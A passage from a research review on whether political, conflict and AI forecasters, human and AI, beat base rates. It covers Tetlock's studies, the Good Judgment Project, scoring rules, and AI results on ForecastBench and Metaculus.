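The models do best on ongoing wars. Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022), three of the organisers, wrote on PRIO's website that a decade of research had greatly improved forecasts of whether ongoing conflicts continue. But Hegre and colleagues note that even very sophisticated models still miss outbreaks in previously peaceful places. In October 2020, for example, Islamic State fighters spread the violence in Mozambique to Tanzania, and most of the country models in the first competition missed it.

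Mittermaier and colleagues find that their model is better at locating violence than at timing it. It raises the forecast for grid cells near recent fighting but can't predict which of them will have deaths. For one cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, more than 99% of the model's forecast samples were zero when serious violence broke out.

They also ranked the model against the five simple rules country by country. Over all countries it came fifth of six on the CRPS, because it always gives violence at least a small probability and so scores slightly worse in peaceful countries than the rule that always predicts zero. It came first in countries that did have deaths that year, which they argue are the cases that matter most. But nobody knows beforehand which countries those will be, and selecting them afterwards favours forecasters who exaggerate risk. The model's better overall CRPS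 is stronger evidence, because it also counts false alarms.

Skill at forecasting onsets would be hard to see even if a model had it. Suppose a peaceful place has a chance p of a war that would kill M people next month, and a forecaster knows both numbers exactly. The expected CRPS is

forecaster: p(1 − p)M

always zero: pM

so the skill score is 1 − (1 − p), which is simply p. A forecaster who correctly identifies a place with a 10% risk, many times the usual rate, has a skill score of only 0.10 there. Where the risk is 1%, perfect knowledge of it earns 0.01. The low grid-level scores therefore don't prove that onsets are unpredictable. A fairer test would take only places without deaths in the past year and compare the forecasts with the base rate of onsets in such places. It would also need many years of data, because there are so few onsets.

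Most of the skill that models do have seems to come from data on past fighting. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) describes a neural network that uses only the pattern of past violence. It had higher average precision than VIEWS's 2020 model, which also used protests, geography and other variables, on all three types of violence tested: wars involving a state, fighting between other armed groups, and attacks on civilians. Average precision rewards ranking the places that turn violent above the others, and much of that ranking comes from places that were already violent.

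The judges of the first VIEWS competition saw limited value in accurate forecasts based on conflict history alone, because diplomats and aid agencies cannot change a country's past. Canada's defence department launched a competition in 2024, with VIEWS as technical partner, that asks teams to submit machine-generated explanations with their forecasts of deaths.

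## Do experts and forecasting tournaments beat base rates on political events?

In the best-known study of expert forecasts, the average political expert was slightly less accurate than rules that extrapolate the recent past. Forecasters in later tournaments did much better, and the best of them almost certainly beat base rates on questions that ran for up to a year. It is uncertain by how much, because the organisers mostly compared them with other forecasters.

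People can use information that conflict models lack, such as a speech or a rumour of a coup, but they can also misread it. Early evidence on their forecasts was discouraging.

### Expert Political Judgment

*Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock tracked the accuracy of professional forecasters from 1987 to 2003. He recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. *the dismal performance* (ayjay, 2010) reports that they included journalists, economists and intelligence analysts, and that the questions included whether Quebec would leave Canada. ayjay counts 82,361 predictions, while Cato Unbound, an online magazine, counts about 28,000. The larger figure probably counts each possible answer separately, since a typical question had three and a third of 82,361 is about 27,450.

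Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes the format. An expert might divide ten points between GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, and above 3.25%. Tetlock scored the answers on calibration and on discrimination, which is close to what Murphy called resolution. He compared the experts with several rivals:

- Equal probabilities put 33% on each answer, like a chimpanzee throwing darts.
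- Undergraduates at Berkeley stood in for people without training.
- Extrapolation rules used base rates or assumed that a country's recent past would continue.
- Formal statistical models estimated from past data how each quantity tends to develop.

The undergraduates did much worse than the experts. The average expert did slightly better than assigning equal probabilities to every outcome and slightly worse than the extrapolation rules. The formal models did far better than all of these. Specialists forecast no better in their own field than experts from other fields did.

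On questions with three possible answers, equal probabilities are perfectly calibrated because exactly one answer always comes true. Experts could beat that baseline only through discrimination, by giving higher probabilities to the outcomes that happened, and their poor calibration offset much of that gain. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, they put too much probability on change and too little on the status quo.

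Suppose the status quo holds half the time, and change in each direction happens a quarter of the time. On the 0-to-1 scale, a forecaster who gives exactly these base rates has an expected Brier score of 0.313, and one who gives all three outcomes equal probabilities scores 0.333. A forecaster with no other information who puts 30% on the status quo and 35% on each kind of change scores 0.343, which is worse than giving equal probabilities.

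Tetlock found that thinking style predicted accuracy better than experience did. "Hedgehogs", who explained events with one big theory, did worse than "foxes", who combined many small ideas. After a wrong forecast, foxes revised their beliefs by 59% of the amount that probability theory requires, and hedgehogs by 19%. But even the most foxlike experts were much less accurate than the formal models.

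Accuracy fell as the lead time grew from one year to five, and how fast it fell varied by region and subject. Hedgehogs were especially poor at long-range forecasts in their own fields. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues object to the popular summary that experts were no better than dart-throwing chimpanzees. They add that the main results contain no evidence about forecasts beyond five years.

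The economist Bryan Caplan objected that the test was unfair to the experts. The questions were hard, and the answers were limited to a few sensible ranges, so experts got no credit for ruling out absurd outcomes, such as an economy growing by a million percent. Easier questions would have widened the experts' lead over a baseline that gives every answer equal probability, but would not have helped them against the extrapolation rules, which also predict that nothing absurd will happen.

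The experts also had little reason to try hard. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that the experts answered anonymously, with no public winners or losers. Their answers therefore show how well experts forecast in a survey, which may be well below their best.

### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, paid five university teams to find out how accurate people can be when they try. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that thousands of volunteers gave the team over a million forecasts on more than 500 events. One question was who would become president of Russia in 2012.

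Volunteers could change a forecast on any day before a question closed, and each forecast stood until they changed it. IARPA calculated a Brier score for every day and averaged the scores over days and questions.

The project assigned volunteers at random to different conditions. In the first year, as Mellers, Stone and colleagues describe in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, some worked alone, some could see what others had forecast, and some worked in teams of about 15. Some also received training in probability, which told them to look for comparable past cases and average several estimates. The 2014 article gives the approximate gains:

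| Source of the gain | Comparison | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting and keeping better forecasters | Other teams' forecasters | 10% |
| Training | No training | 10% |
| Teams or prediction markets | Working alone | 10% |
| Better aggregation | Unweighted average | 35% |

The aggregation rule converts each probability to odds, takes the geometric mean and raises the result to a power. It also gives more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. The power matters because forecasters often have different pieces of evidence. Suppose two people start from 50%, and each learns a different fact that moves them to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who knew both facts would say 84%. Squaring odds of 70 to 30 gives 49 to 9, which is also 84%.

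The best version of this rule was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. It beat the simple average of forecasts from untrained volunteers who worked alone by 60%, and the other research teams by 40%.

Those are large margins, but none is measured against a naive baseline. A crowd's average is usually harder to beat than a base rate, but not always. If a crowd scores 0.20 on questions where the base rate would have scored 0.16, a forecaster who scores 0.17 is 15% better than the crowd and still has negative skill against the base rate. The 86.2%, like Finley's 96.6%, does not show skill on its own, because that depends on how a naive baseline would have done on the same questions.

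Each year the Good Judgment Project put the most accurate 2% of its volunteers, the superforecasters, into elite teams. They have since become the usual human benchmark for AI systems. Their average accuracy did not fall the following year, which Mellers and colleagues take as a sign of skill. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. Since roughly 30% lost it, luck must have played some part in their selection, though working with other superforecasters may have offset this in the group's average. Among all volunteers, accuracy in one year had a correlation of 0.65 with accuracy in the next, which is far too high for luck alone to explain.

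Kokotajlo also quotes the claim that the project beat a prediction market of professional analysts who had access to classified information by 25–30%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* attributes such results to the project's best aggregation method rather than to superforecasters.

### Scoring a forecaster against the base rate

Suppose each of five questions asks whether a particular leader will lose office within a year, and 20% of comparable leaders did in the past. The last column shows the error of someone who always forecasts 20%.

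| Leader | Forecast | Outcome | Forecaster's squared error | Base rate's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | Stayed | 0.0100 | 0.04 |
| B | 5% | Stayed | 0.0025 | 0.04 |
| C | 60% | Left | 0.1600 | 0.64 |
| D | 30% | Stayed | 0.0900 | 0.04 |
| E | 15% | Stayed | 0.0225 | 0.04 |
| Average | | | 0.057 | 0.16 |

The forecaster's skill score is 1 − 0.057/0.16, or 0.64. Leader C accounts for nearly all of it. If C had stayed in office, the forecaster's average error would have been 0.097 and the base rate's 0.04, for a skill score of −1.4. It takes hundreds of questions before the outcome for one leader no longer has much effect on the score.

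The Good Judgment Project had hundreds of questions, but the published results rarely include a comparison with base rates. Mellers, McCoy and Tetlock suggest a reason when they describe geopolitics as a field with elusive reference classes and data that are hard to quantify. For example, a clash between two particular navies in a particular sea has no obvious base rate, unlike a leader's fall from power.

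Still, the published scores allow a rough estimate. After halving to convert them to the 0-to-1 scale, Kokotajlo's figures put random guessing at about 0.27, a middling volunteer at 0.16, and both the best superforecasters and the project's aggregate at about 0.07. If all the questions were yes-or-no, their skill against a constant base rate would depend on how often the answer was yes:

| Share of "yes" | Base rate's Brier score | Middling volunteer's skill | Aggregate's skill |
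|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | −0.78 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

IARPA chose questions for which a reasonable probability lay between 10% and 90%, so the share of events that happened is unlikely to be much below 10%. The aggregate forecast therefore almost certainly beat always forecasting the base rate, but the typical volunteer may not have.

The table somewhat favors the forecasters, because they could update their forecasts every day while the base rate stayed constant. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening within 300 days and is equally likely to happen at any time. If it hasn't happened after 200 days, the chance for the remaining 100 is only about 7%. A fair baseline would fall as the deadline approached, and this adjustment requires no insight into politics.

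The training offers some indirect evidence that base rates are hard to do without. The project asked trained forecasters which of the training's principles they had used when explaining a forecast, and only looking for comparable cases was associated with significantly better accuracy. The best forecasters probably start from base rates and then improve on them.

### Updated forecasts and time-weighted scores

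The usual method of daily scoring leaves out the days before a person's first forecast on a question. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, argue that this rewards waiting, since most questions get easier as news comes in.

On a hypothetical question that stays open for 100 days, about an event that doesn't happen, Anna forecasts 40% for the first 50 days and 10% for the rest. Ben makes no forecast for the first 50 days and then forecasts 10%. Anna's average Brier score is 0.085 and Ben's is 0.01 (lower is better), although their forecasts were identical whenever both had one.

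A few studies instead give Ben the average error of everyone who had a forecast on the days he missed. He can still gain by waiting, because the group's forecasts improve too. Schuler and colleagues prefer to score each missing day as if he had given every answer the same probability, which gives an error of 0.25 on a yes-or-no question. Ben's average error is then 0.13, and Anna is ahead.

They also want late errors to count more than early ones, because late questions are easier. In their recommended version the weight rises in a straight line, so day 100 counts a hundred times as much as day 1:

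time-weighted score = sum of (day number × that day's Brier score) / sum of day numbers

Anna now scores 0.048 and Ben 0.071. The score remains strictly proper, because the weights don't depend on the forecast or the outcome.

Schuler and colleagues rescored 9,694 forecasters on 498 questions from the four years of tournaments and concluded that training and teamwork may not improve foresight when measured this way. The 10% gains are therefore less certain, since they seem to depend partly on how the scoring treats timing.

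The case for the straight-line weights is weaker than the case for penalising missing days. One argument for them is that superforecasters score better under this rule than under others, but anyone who updates often will do well when late days count most, even without foreseeing anything early. Governments usually need early forecasts more than late ones. Schuler and colleagues reply that an accurate early forecast followed by an inaccurate late one was probably lucky. It would be simpler to compare each day's forecast with a baseline for the same day, which adjusts for difficulty without a choice of weights.

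### From weeks to a year

Most of IARPA's questions were about events more than a month but less than a year away. Over all four years, superforecasters' predictions 300 days before a question closed were more accurate than ordinary forecasters' predictions 100 days before, even though the ordinary forecasters had 200 more days of news.

This comparison doesn't show how far ahead anyone beats a simple rule. Accuracy improves as the deadline approaches even for a rule that only watches the calendar. For the event with a 20% chance of happening within 300 days, the rule's expected scores, as long as the event hasn't yet happened, are:

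| Days left | Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 20% | 0.16 |
| 100 | 7% | 0.07 |
| 30 | 2% | 0.02 |

A forecaster whose Brier score fell from 0.12 to 0.06 over the same period would be twice as accurate by that measure, but their skill score would have dropped from 0.25 to about 0.10. Questions also stay open for different lengths of time. Only those open for at least 300 days can have a 300-day forecast, and they may be easier or harder than the rest.

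Moore, Swift and colleagues found in *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* that the tournament's forecasters showed about as little overconfidence as weather forecasters do. That is a clear improvement on the experts of the 1990s, but good calibration alone does not show that forecasters beat base rates.

Kokotajlo reads the evidence as showing that geopolitical events are somewhat predictable up to two years ahead and much less predictable at five, ten or twenty years. No one has measured the predictability horizon for political questions in the strict sense used for weather and economic growth. Measuring it would require a large set of questions with a base rate recorded for each lead time.

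### Borders and bombs, 25 years ahead

Tetlock did ask a few people to look much further ahead. In 1988 he asked 13 forecasters which countries would officially declare that they had nuclear weapons, and prove it with a verified test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 forecasters the same question and also asked them about changes to national borders, including secessions. The last deadline passed in 2022, and Tetlock and colleagues then scored the forecasts.

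Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose questions about things that change slowly, in at least 5% but fewer than 25% of cases over 25 years. Questions that are too hard or too easy can't show whether expertise helps. Nobody can name the US president 25 years ahead, so experts and non-experts would both score about the same as a base rate. Everyone would correctly predict that Iceland won't build a nuclear bomb, so that question wouldn't distinguish experts from non-experts either.

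The table gives average Brier scores. A no-change forecast puts 0% on every question, so its score equals the share of cases that changed.

| Question | Years ahead | Share that changed | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| | 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
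| | 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Measured against the base rate, the proliferation experts had a skill score of about 0.5 at 25 years, and the non-experts about 0.2. On borders, specialists did no better than anyone else, and the skill score fell from about 0.36 at ten years to 0.12 at 25. Even 0.12 may overstate the forecasters' skill, because the 25-year border forecasts had a logarithmic score of 0.51, while always forecasting the base rate would have scored about 0.53.

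The proliferation experts succeeded without raising false alarms more often than the non-experts. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to countries that did declare a bomb and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for the non-experts. When they gave a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the non-experts.

They managed this while spending about a minute per country and answering only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of all the judgments in the study were zero.

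The base rate in this test is calculated from the outcomes themselves, which makes it harder to beat, but it also gives Sweden the same chance as North Korea, which makes it easier. A slightly better rule would put 50% on the five countries that Tetlock and colleagues name as having active weapons programmes (North Korea, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and Libya) and 0% on the other 16 entries in the 1997 list. Two of the five had declared a bomb by 2022, so this rule's Brier score is 5 × 0.25/21, or 0.06. The experts' 0.05 covers both years' forecasts, so the comparison is rough, but most of their lead over the base rate seems to come from knowing which countries already had weapons programmes.

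The sample is also smaller than it looks. The nuclear questions produced ten "yes" answers across the two surveys and three lead times, all concerning India, Pakistan or North Korea. Pakistan's 1998 tests followed India's, so even the three countries' outcomes are not independent.

### The sceptics' reply

Sceptics of long-range forecasting say that Tetlock and colleagues biased their results by choosing slow-moving variables. Tetlock and colleagues concede the point, writing that the results come from "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". But they argue that the experts' lead does not depend on the easy cases, because it holds whether one counts only the three countries that declared a nuclear bomb, adds Iran, or also adds Iraq, Syria and Libya.

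Counting only the countries that declared a bomb is a poor test, because it favours whoever gave the highest probabilities. The wider sets are more convincing because they include countries that stopped short, but they show only that specialists beat generalists. They don't show whether specialists beat a forecast based on a list of active weapons programmes. Tetlock and colleagues themselves suggest that the answers to four simple questions, starting with whether a country has such a programme, might be enough to reproduce the experts' forecasts.

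Slow-moving variables have predictable features, and nuclear proliferation can be forecast to some degree 25 years ahead. It is unclear how far this extends to other subjects, because the same method gave specialists no advantage on borders. Sceptics can still treat proliferation as a lucky exception, and evidence from one period of history can't refute them.

Tetlock and colleagues also extrapolated their error curves and estimated that border forecasts would be no better than a coin toss after a little more than 50 years. But the base rate is harder to beat than a coin toss, and after 25 years the forecasters' accuracy had already fallen almost to that of the base rate.

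In 1997 they also asked about the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. The proliferation experts put it at 5% and the others at 13%. Nobody used one in that period, so a forecast of zero got a perfect score. If someone had, the experts would have scored worse than the others.

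## Do AI systems forecast world events better than simple rules?

The best AI systems almost certainly forecast yes-or-no questions about the coming weeks and months better than a base rate, and on some tests they now match superforecasters. Very few have beaten the market price that came with the question. The systems use large language models, and most of the strongest ones also search the news before they answer.

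### Tests on old questions

The quickest way to test a model is a backtest, which uses old questions whose outcomes occurred after the model's training data ends. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) backtested 12 models on 334 questions that Metaculus had asked between July and September 2024. Each model received summaries of earlier news articles and made five forecasts per question.

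According to Metaculus, about 70% of the questions on its main site resolve "no", so always forecasting 30% would get a Brier score of about 0.21. The last column is based on the assumption that Lu's questions had the same mix. All four models are from OpenAI.

| Model | Brier score | Skill against always 50% | Skill against a 30% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
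| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.274 | −0.10 | −0.31 |

OpenAI released o3 only eight months after this version of GPT-4o. Lu still found that even the best models were significantly less accurate than a group of expert forecasters.

Backtests, which score a system on questions that have already resolved, can leak the answers. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *ForecastBench* that a model's official cutoff date is only an estimate, and that later stages of training can add newer facts. The stated cutoff for o3 is May 2024, but OpenAI released the model in April 2025, months after most of Lu's questions had resolved. Search can also leak answers, because a news site may edit an article after its publication date. So can the choice of questions. If a 2025 set of resolved questions includes one about whether something will happen by 2030, the answer is usually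 "yes", because the question resolved early. Developers can also keep adjusting a system until it does well on the old questions.

Lu checked for leaks through search by collecting the news for another 130 questions on the day each one opened. The models did about as well on these as on the main set, which is weak evidence against leaks through search. The check did not test for leaks through training.

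### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench avoids leaks by using only questions whose answers nobody knows yet. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, runs it. Every two weeks the institute releases 500 yes-or-no questions of two kinds, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

Half of the questions are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates, Wikipedia, and public data on the economy, share prices, armed conflict and protests. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots in a coming 30-day period than its recent average. Another was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record a month later. Dataset questions require forecasts at up to eight lead times, from a week to ten years.

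The other half are market questions from the platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. An example is whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by a given date. On the main leaderboard, contestants also get the platform's own forecast from ten days before the deadline. I call this forecast the price, although some platforms average people's forecasts instead of running a market.

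In July 2024, the institute recruited 39 superforecasters as a human benchmark and scored their median forecast on 200 of the questions. On the dataset questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.118, compared with 0.138 for the best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 0.153 for members of the public. Measured against a constant forecast of 50%, their skill scores were 0.53, 0.45 and 0.39, respectively.

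But 50% is a weak baseline for many dataset questions. For example, a no-change rule would give a probability near 100% that McIntosh keeps her record. In the earlier example that mixed questions about leaders and a share index, a rule based only on question type scored 0.135, slightly better than Claude. The mix here is different, but a fair baseline would still use each template's base rate. The institute's announcements mainly compare models with people, so they don't show how much of the models' accuracy on dataset questions such a rule could match.

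Contestants answer different questions, so the institute corrects for difficulty. On dataset questions, a regression estimates each question's difficulty from the scores of everyone who answered it. On market questions, the difficulty is the squared error of the price on the deadline day:

adjusted score = average of (forecaster's squared error − price's squared error)

A forecaster who scores 0.10 where the price scored 0.12 gets −0.02, and one who scores 0.07 where the price scored 0.05 gets +0.02. The second has the better raw score but did worse than the market. This is a measure of skill with the market price as the baseline, in the form of a plain difference, as Wheatcroft recommends. The published number hides this, because the institute converts it to an index on which higher is better:

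Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

C is the average squared error of the market price over all market questions. Always forecasting 50% gives an index of about 50, and perfect forecasts give 100.

### Beating the price or copying it

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what a contestant would score by handing back the price unchanged. These are the scores on market questions as of 11 August 2026:

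| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own model runs, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own model runs, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price that contestants get | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the deadline day | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters (2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The institute runs its own models with basic prompts. Without the market price, their forecasts were barely more accurate than a coin toss. With it, they were much more accurate, but still less accurate than the price itself.

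Some models almost copy the market prices they are given. Bastani and colleagues found that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. In October 2025 it ranked first among models on market questions, ahead of several newer ones. Its accuracy came from the traders, so anyone who already had the price would have learned almost nothing from its forecasts.

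Dominus tested 527 forecasters against the price and found 442 significantly worse. None was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Dominus describes this as losing to the price contestants had, but the test uses the price on the deadline day, which is ten days newer. The newer price is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084 for the older one. The older price is the fairer comparison, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries (75%) scored no better than copying it.

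On 57 resolved questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 and the deadline-day market price had 0.100, which gives the superforecasters a skill score of 0.17 against the market. When Dominus tests each forecaster alone, the probability of getting so large a lead by luck is about 2% for the superforecasters and 0.4% for Cassi's system. Dominus argues that neither figure needs correcting for the 527 tests, because other people had singled out both forecasters beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start. But the institute singled out Cassi's system because it was at the top of this leaderboard, so some of its lead is probably luck.

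A forecast can be less accurate than the market price and still contain useful information. If a model has a Brier score of 0.09, the market has 0.08, and their forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, averaging the two forecasts gives a score of 0.085 − 0.01 = 0.075, which is better than either. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus, measured this extra information over 25 rounds of ForecastBench. The extra information was close to zero for leading models and did not grow with model size. It was at least ten times as large for the superforecasters, though they took part in only one round.

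### Interest rates

The Financial Times compared how well an AI system, the market and superforecasters predicted the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions from November 2024 on. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) reports the results. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

The AI system was only as accurate as the market, so its skill against the market was about zero, though it may well have looked skilful against a naive baseline. In its explanation for the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", and it had also started from market prices before the September 2025 meeting. This was a backtest with controls on what the model could know. A leak of later information would have helped the AI system, so leakage can't explain why it failed to beat the market.

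Before the Fed's September 2025 meeting, Good Judgment's superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system dipped below 90%. The Fed cut rates, so the superforecasters did best. But if the market was at 92%, its squared error was only 0.0064, so they gained very little by being certain. Had the Fed not cut, they would have scored 1 and the market 0.85, and that difference of 0.15 would have cancelled the gains from 24 such successes, or three years of meetings.

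Good Judgment's *Alternative data* describes an earlier Financial Times comparison that found the superforecasters 30% more accurate than futures prices in 2024–2025. The result is promising but rests on few decisions, because the Fed holds only eight scheduled meetings a year.

### Parity with superforecasters

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning. The institute tested whether each system's accuracy differed from the superforecasters', counting a p-value below 0.05 as a significant difference. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system,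 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

The lack of a detected difference doesn't show that Cassi's system and the superforecasters are equally good. The superforecasters' score is uncertain because only 57 of their market questions have resolved, and those questions count for half of the overall score, as much as their 521 resolved dataset forecasts. Dominus's margin of error implies a Brier Index between about 73 and 80 for the superforecasters, so Cassi's system could be clearly better or clearly worse.

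The evidence is stronger on dataset questions, where 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary board, though some may later fall below them. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on that board in March 2026, and three had fallen below by April.

On market questions, the superforecasters led the best AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 in April but trailed it by 75.6 to 76.6 in August. Their forecasts, made in 2024, did not change. Their score fell because C rose by 37% as harder questions resolved, which lowers everyone's index. The AI systems did improve, though. In April, the best of them scored less than the 76.3 that a forecaster would have got by copying the market price on deadline day, and in August Cassi's system scored about four points more than the equivalent.

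Good Judgment replied that the institute was comparing improving machines with human forecasts from July 2024. The objection is fair, and the institute warns that the comparison gets less reliable with time. The problem matters most for dataset questions, where the 2024 forecasters and a new system are linked only by a chain of models that answered some of the same questions. On market questions the link is the price, so the comparison assumes that prices are as hard to beat now as in 2024. If traders have improved since then, perhaps by using AI, the comparison is instead unfair to the AI systems.

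Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, which is only partly true. Karger and colleagues write that about halfway through the nine-day exercise, the superforecasters could see and discuss one another's forecasts. But each question averaged about eight forecasts, while Good Judgment normally uses at least 16 people and lets them update.

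Its third complaint is that many market questions can be answered from databases, such as whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, while its clients ask about new situations with little data. This limits what parity on market questions shows, but it isn't evidence that people would do better on the harder ones. There is some evidence of a gap on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the institute found AI systems significantly worse at these about a year earlier, and that experts there still thought them worse than top superforecasters.

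The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 to replace the old benchmark. It had probably not published results from that round by 19 November, because Alexander's article of that date still cites the July result.

### Metaculus's live contests

Metaculus has a more direct comparison, because its bots and professionals answer the same questions at the same time. In early 2026 it had ten professionals, chosen for their records, forecast 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. They had three days per question and could talk to each other. Metaculus compared them with a team of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on other questions. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half, so their news was at least as recent. They could not see the professionals' forecasts but could look up market prices elsewhere.

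The score for a yes-or-no question that resolves "yes" is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability)

A score of −20 means the bots typically put about 18% less probability on what happened. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest margin, and I calculated its interval from the p-value.

| Contest | Bots' margin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
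| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The professionals clearly won in mid-2025 and tied a year later. The summer sample is too small to rule out a five-point lead for either side. But the change since 2025 is far too large to be luck, and it agrees with ForecastBench's results.

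Only the best bots tied with the professionals. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the professionals in the summer. Individual professionals held the top four places in a combined ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

Bots did better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places on 20 August, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

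## Have forecasters of AI progress beaten simple rules?

Forecasters of AI progress have beaten no-change forecasts on most of the few questions that have resolved, but there is little evidence that they beat trend extrapolation. No-change is a weak baseline for these questions because the best score on a test of AI ability can rise but not fall.

### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 169 superforecasters and experts 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with two simple rules.

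Individual forecasters did not beat either a no-change rule or trend extrapolation. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individuals. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly.

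These comparisons pool all subjects, so they don't show how the rules did on AI alone. The forecasters themselves did badly on AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
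| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A no-change forecast would have given all four no chance, so it was even further off.

If each figure is the chance a forecaster gave to a result at least this good, a well-calibrated forecaster's figures should average about 50% over many questions. If the four questions were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would have about a 0.1% chance of an average as low as the superforecasters' and about a 4% chance of one as low as the experts'. But the questions weren't independent, because language models improved faster than people expected, and this affected all four. If the questions had been perfectly correlated, the chances would be about 10% and 25%. The true chances are somewhere in between, so the superforecasters' record looks worse than bad luck would explain, while the experts'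 may not be.

The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

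### The 2025 survey

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to forecast what would happen in AI during 2025. The 421 respondents came mostly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three quarters said they had worked or studied in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was unusually optimistic about the pace of AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published the results.

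Because each question has a single outcome, the skill scores below use absolute errors instead of squared ones. On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low and the no-change forecast 47 points too low, so the skill score is 1 − 20/47, or 0.57. The last column uses a more recent starting value where there is one.

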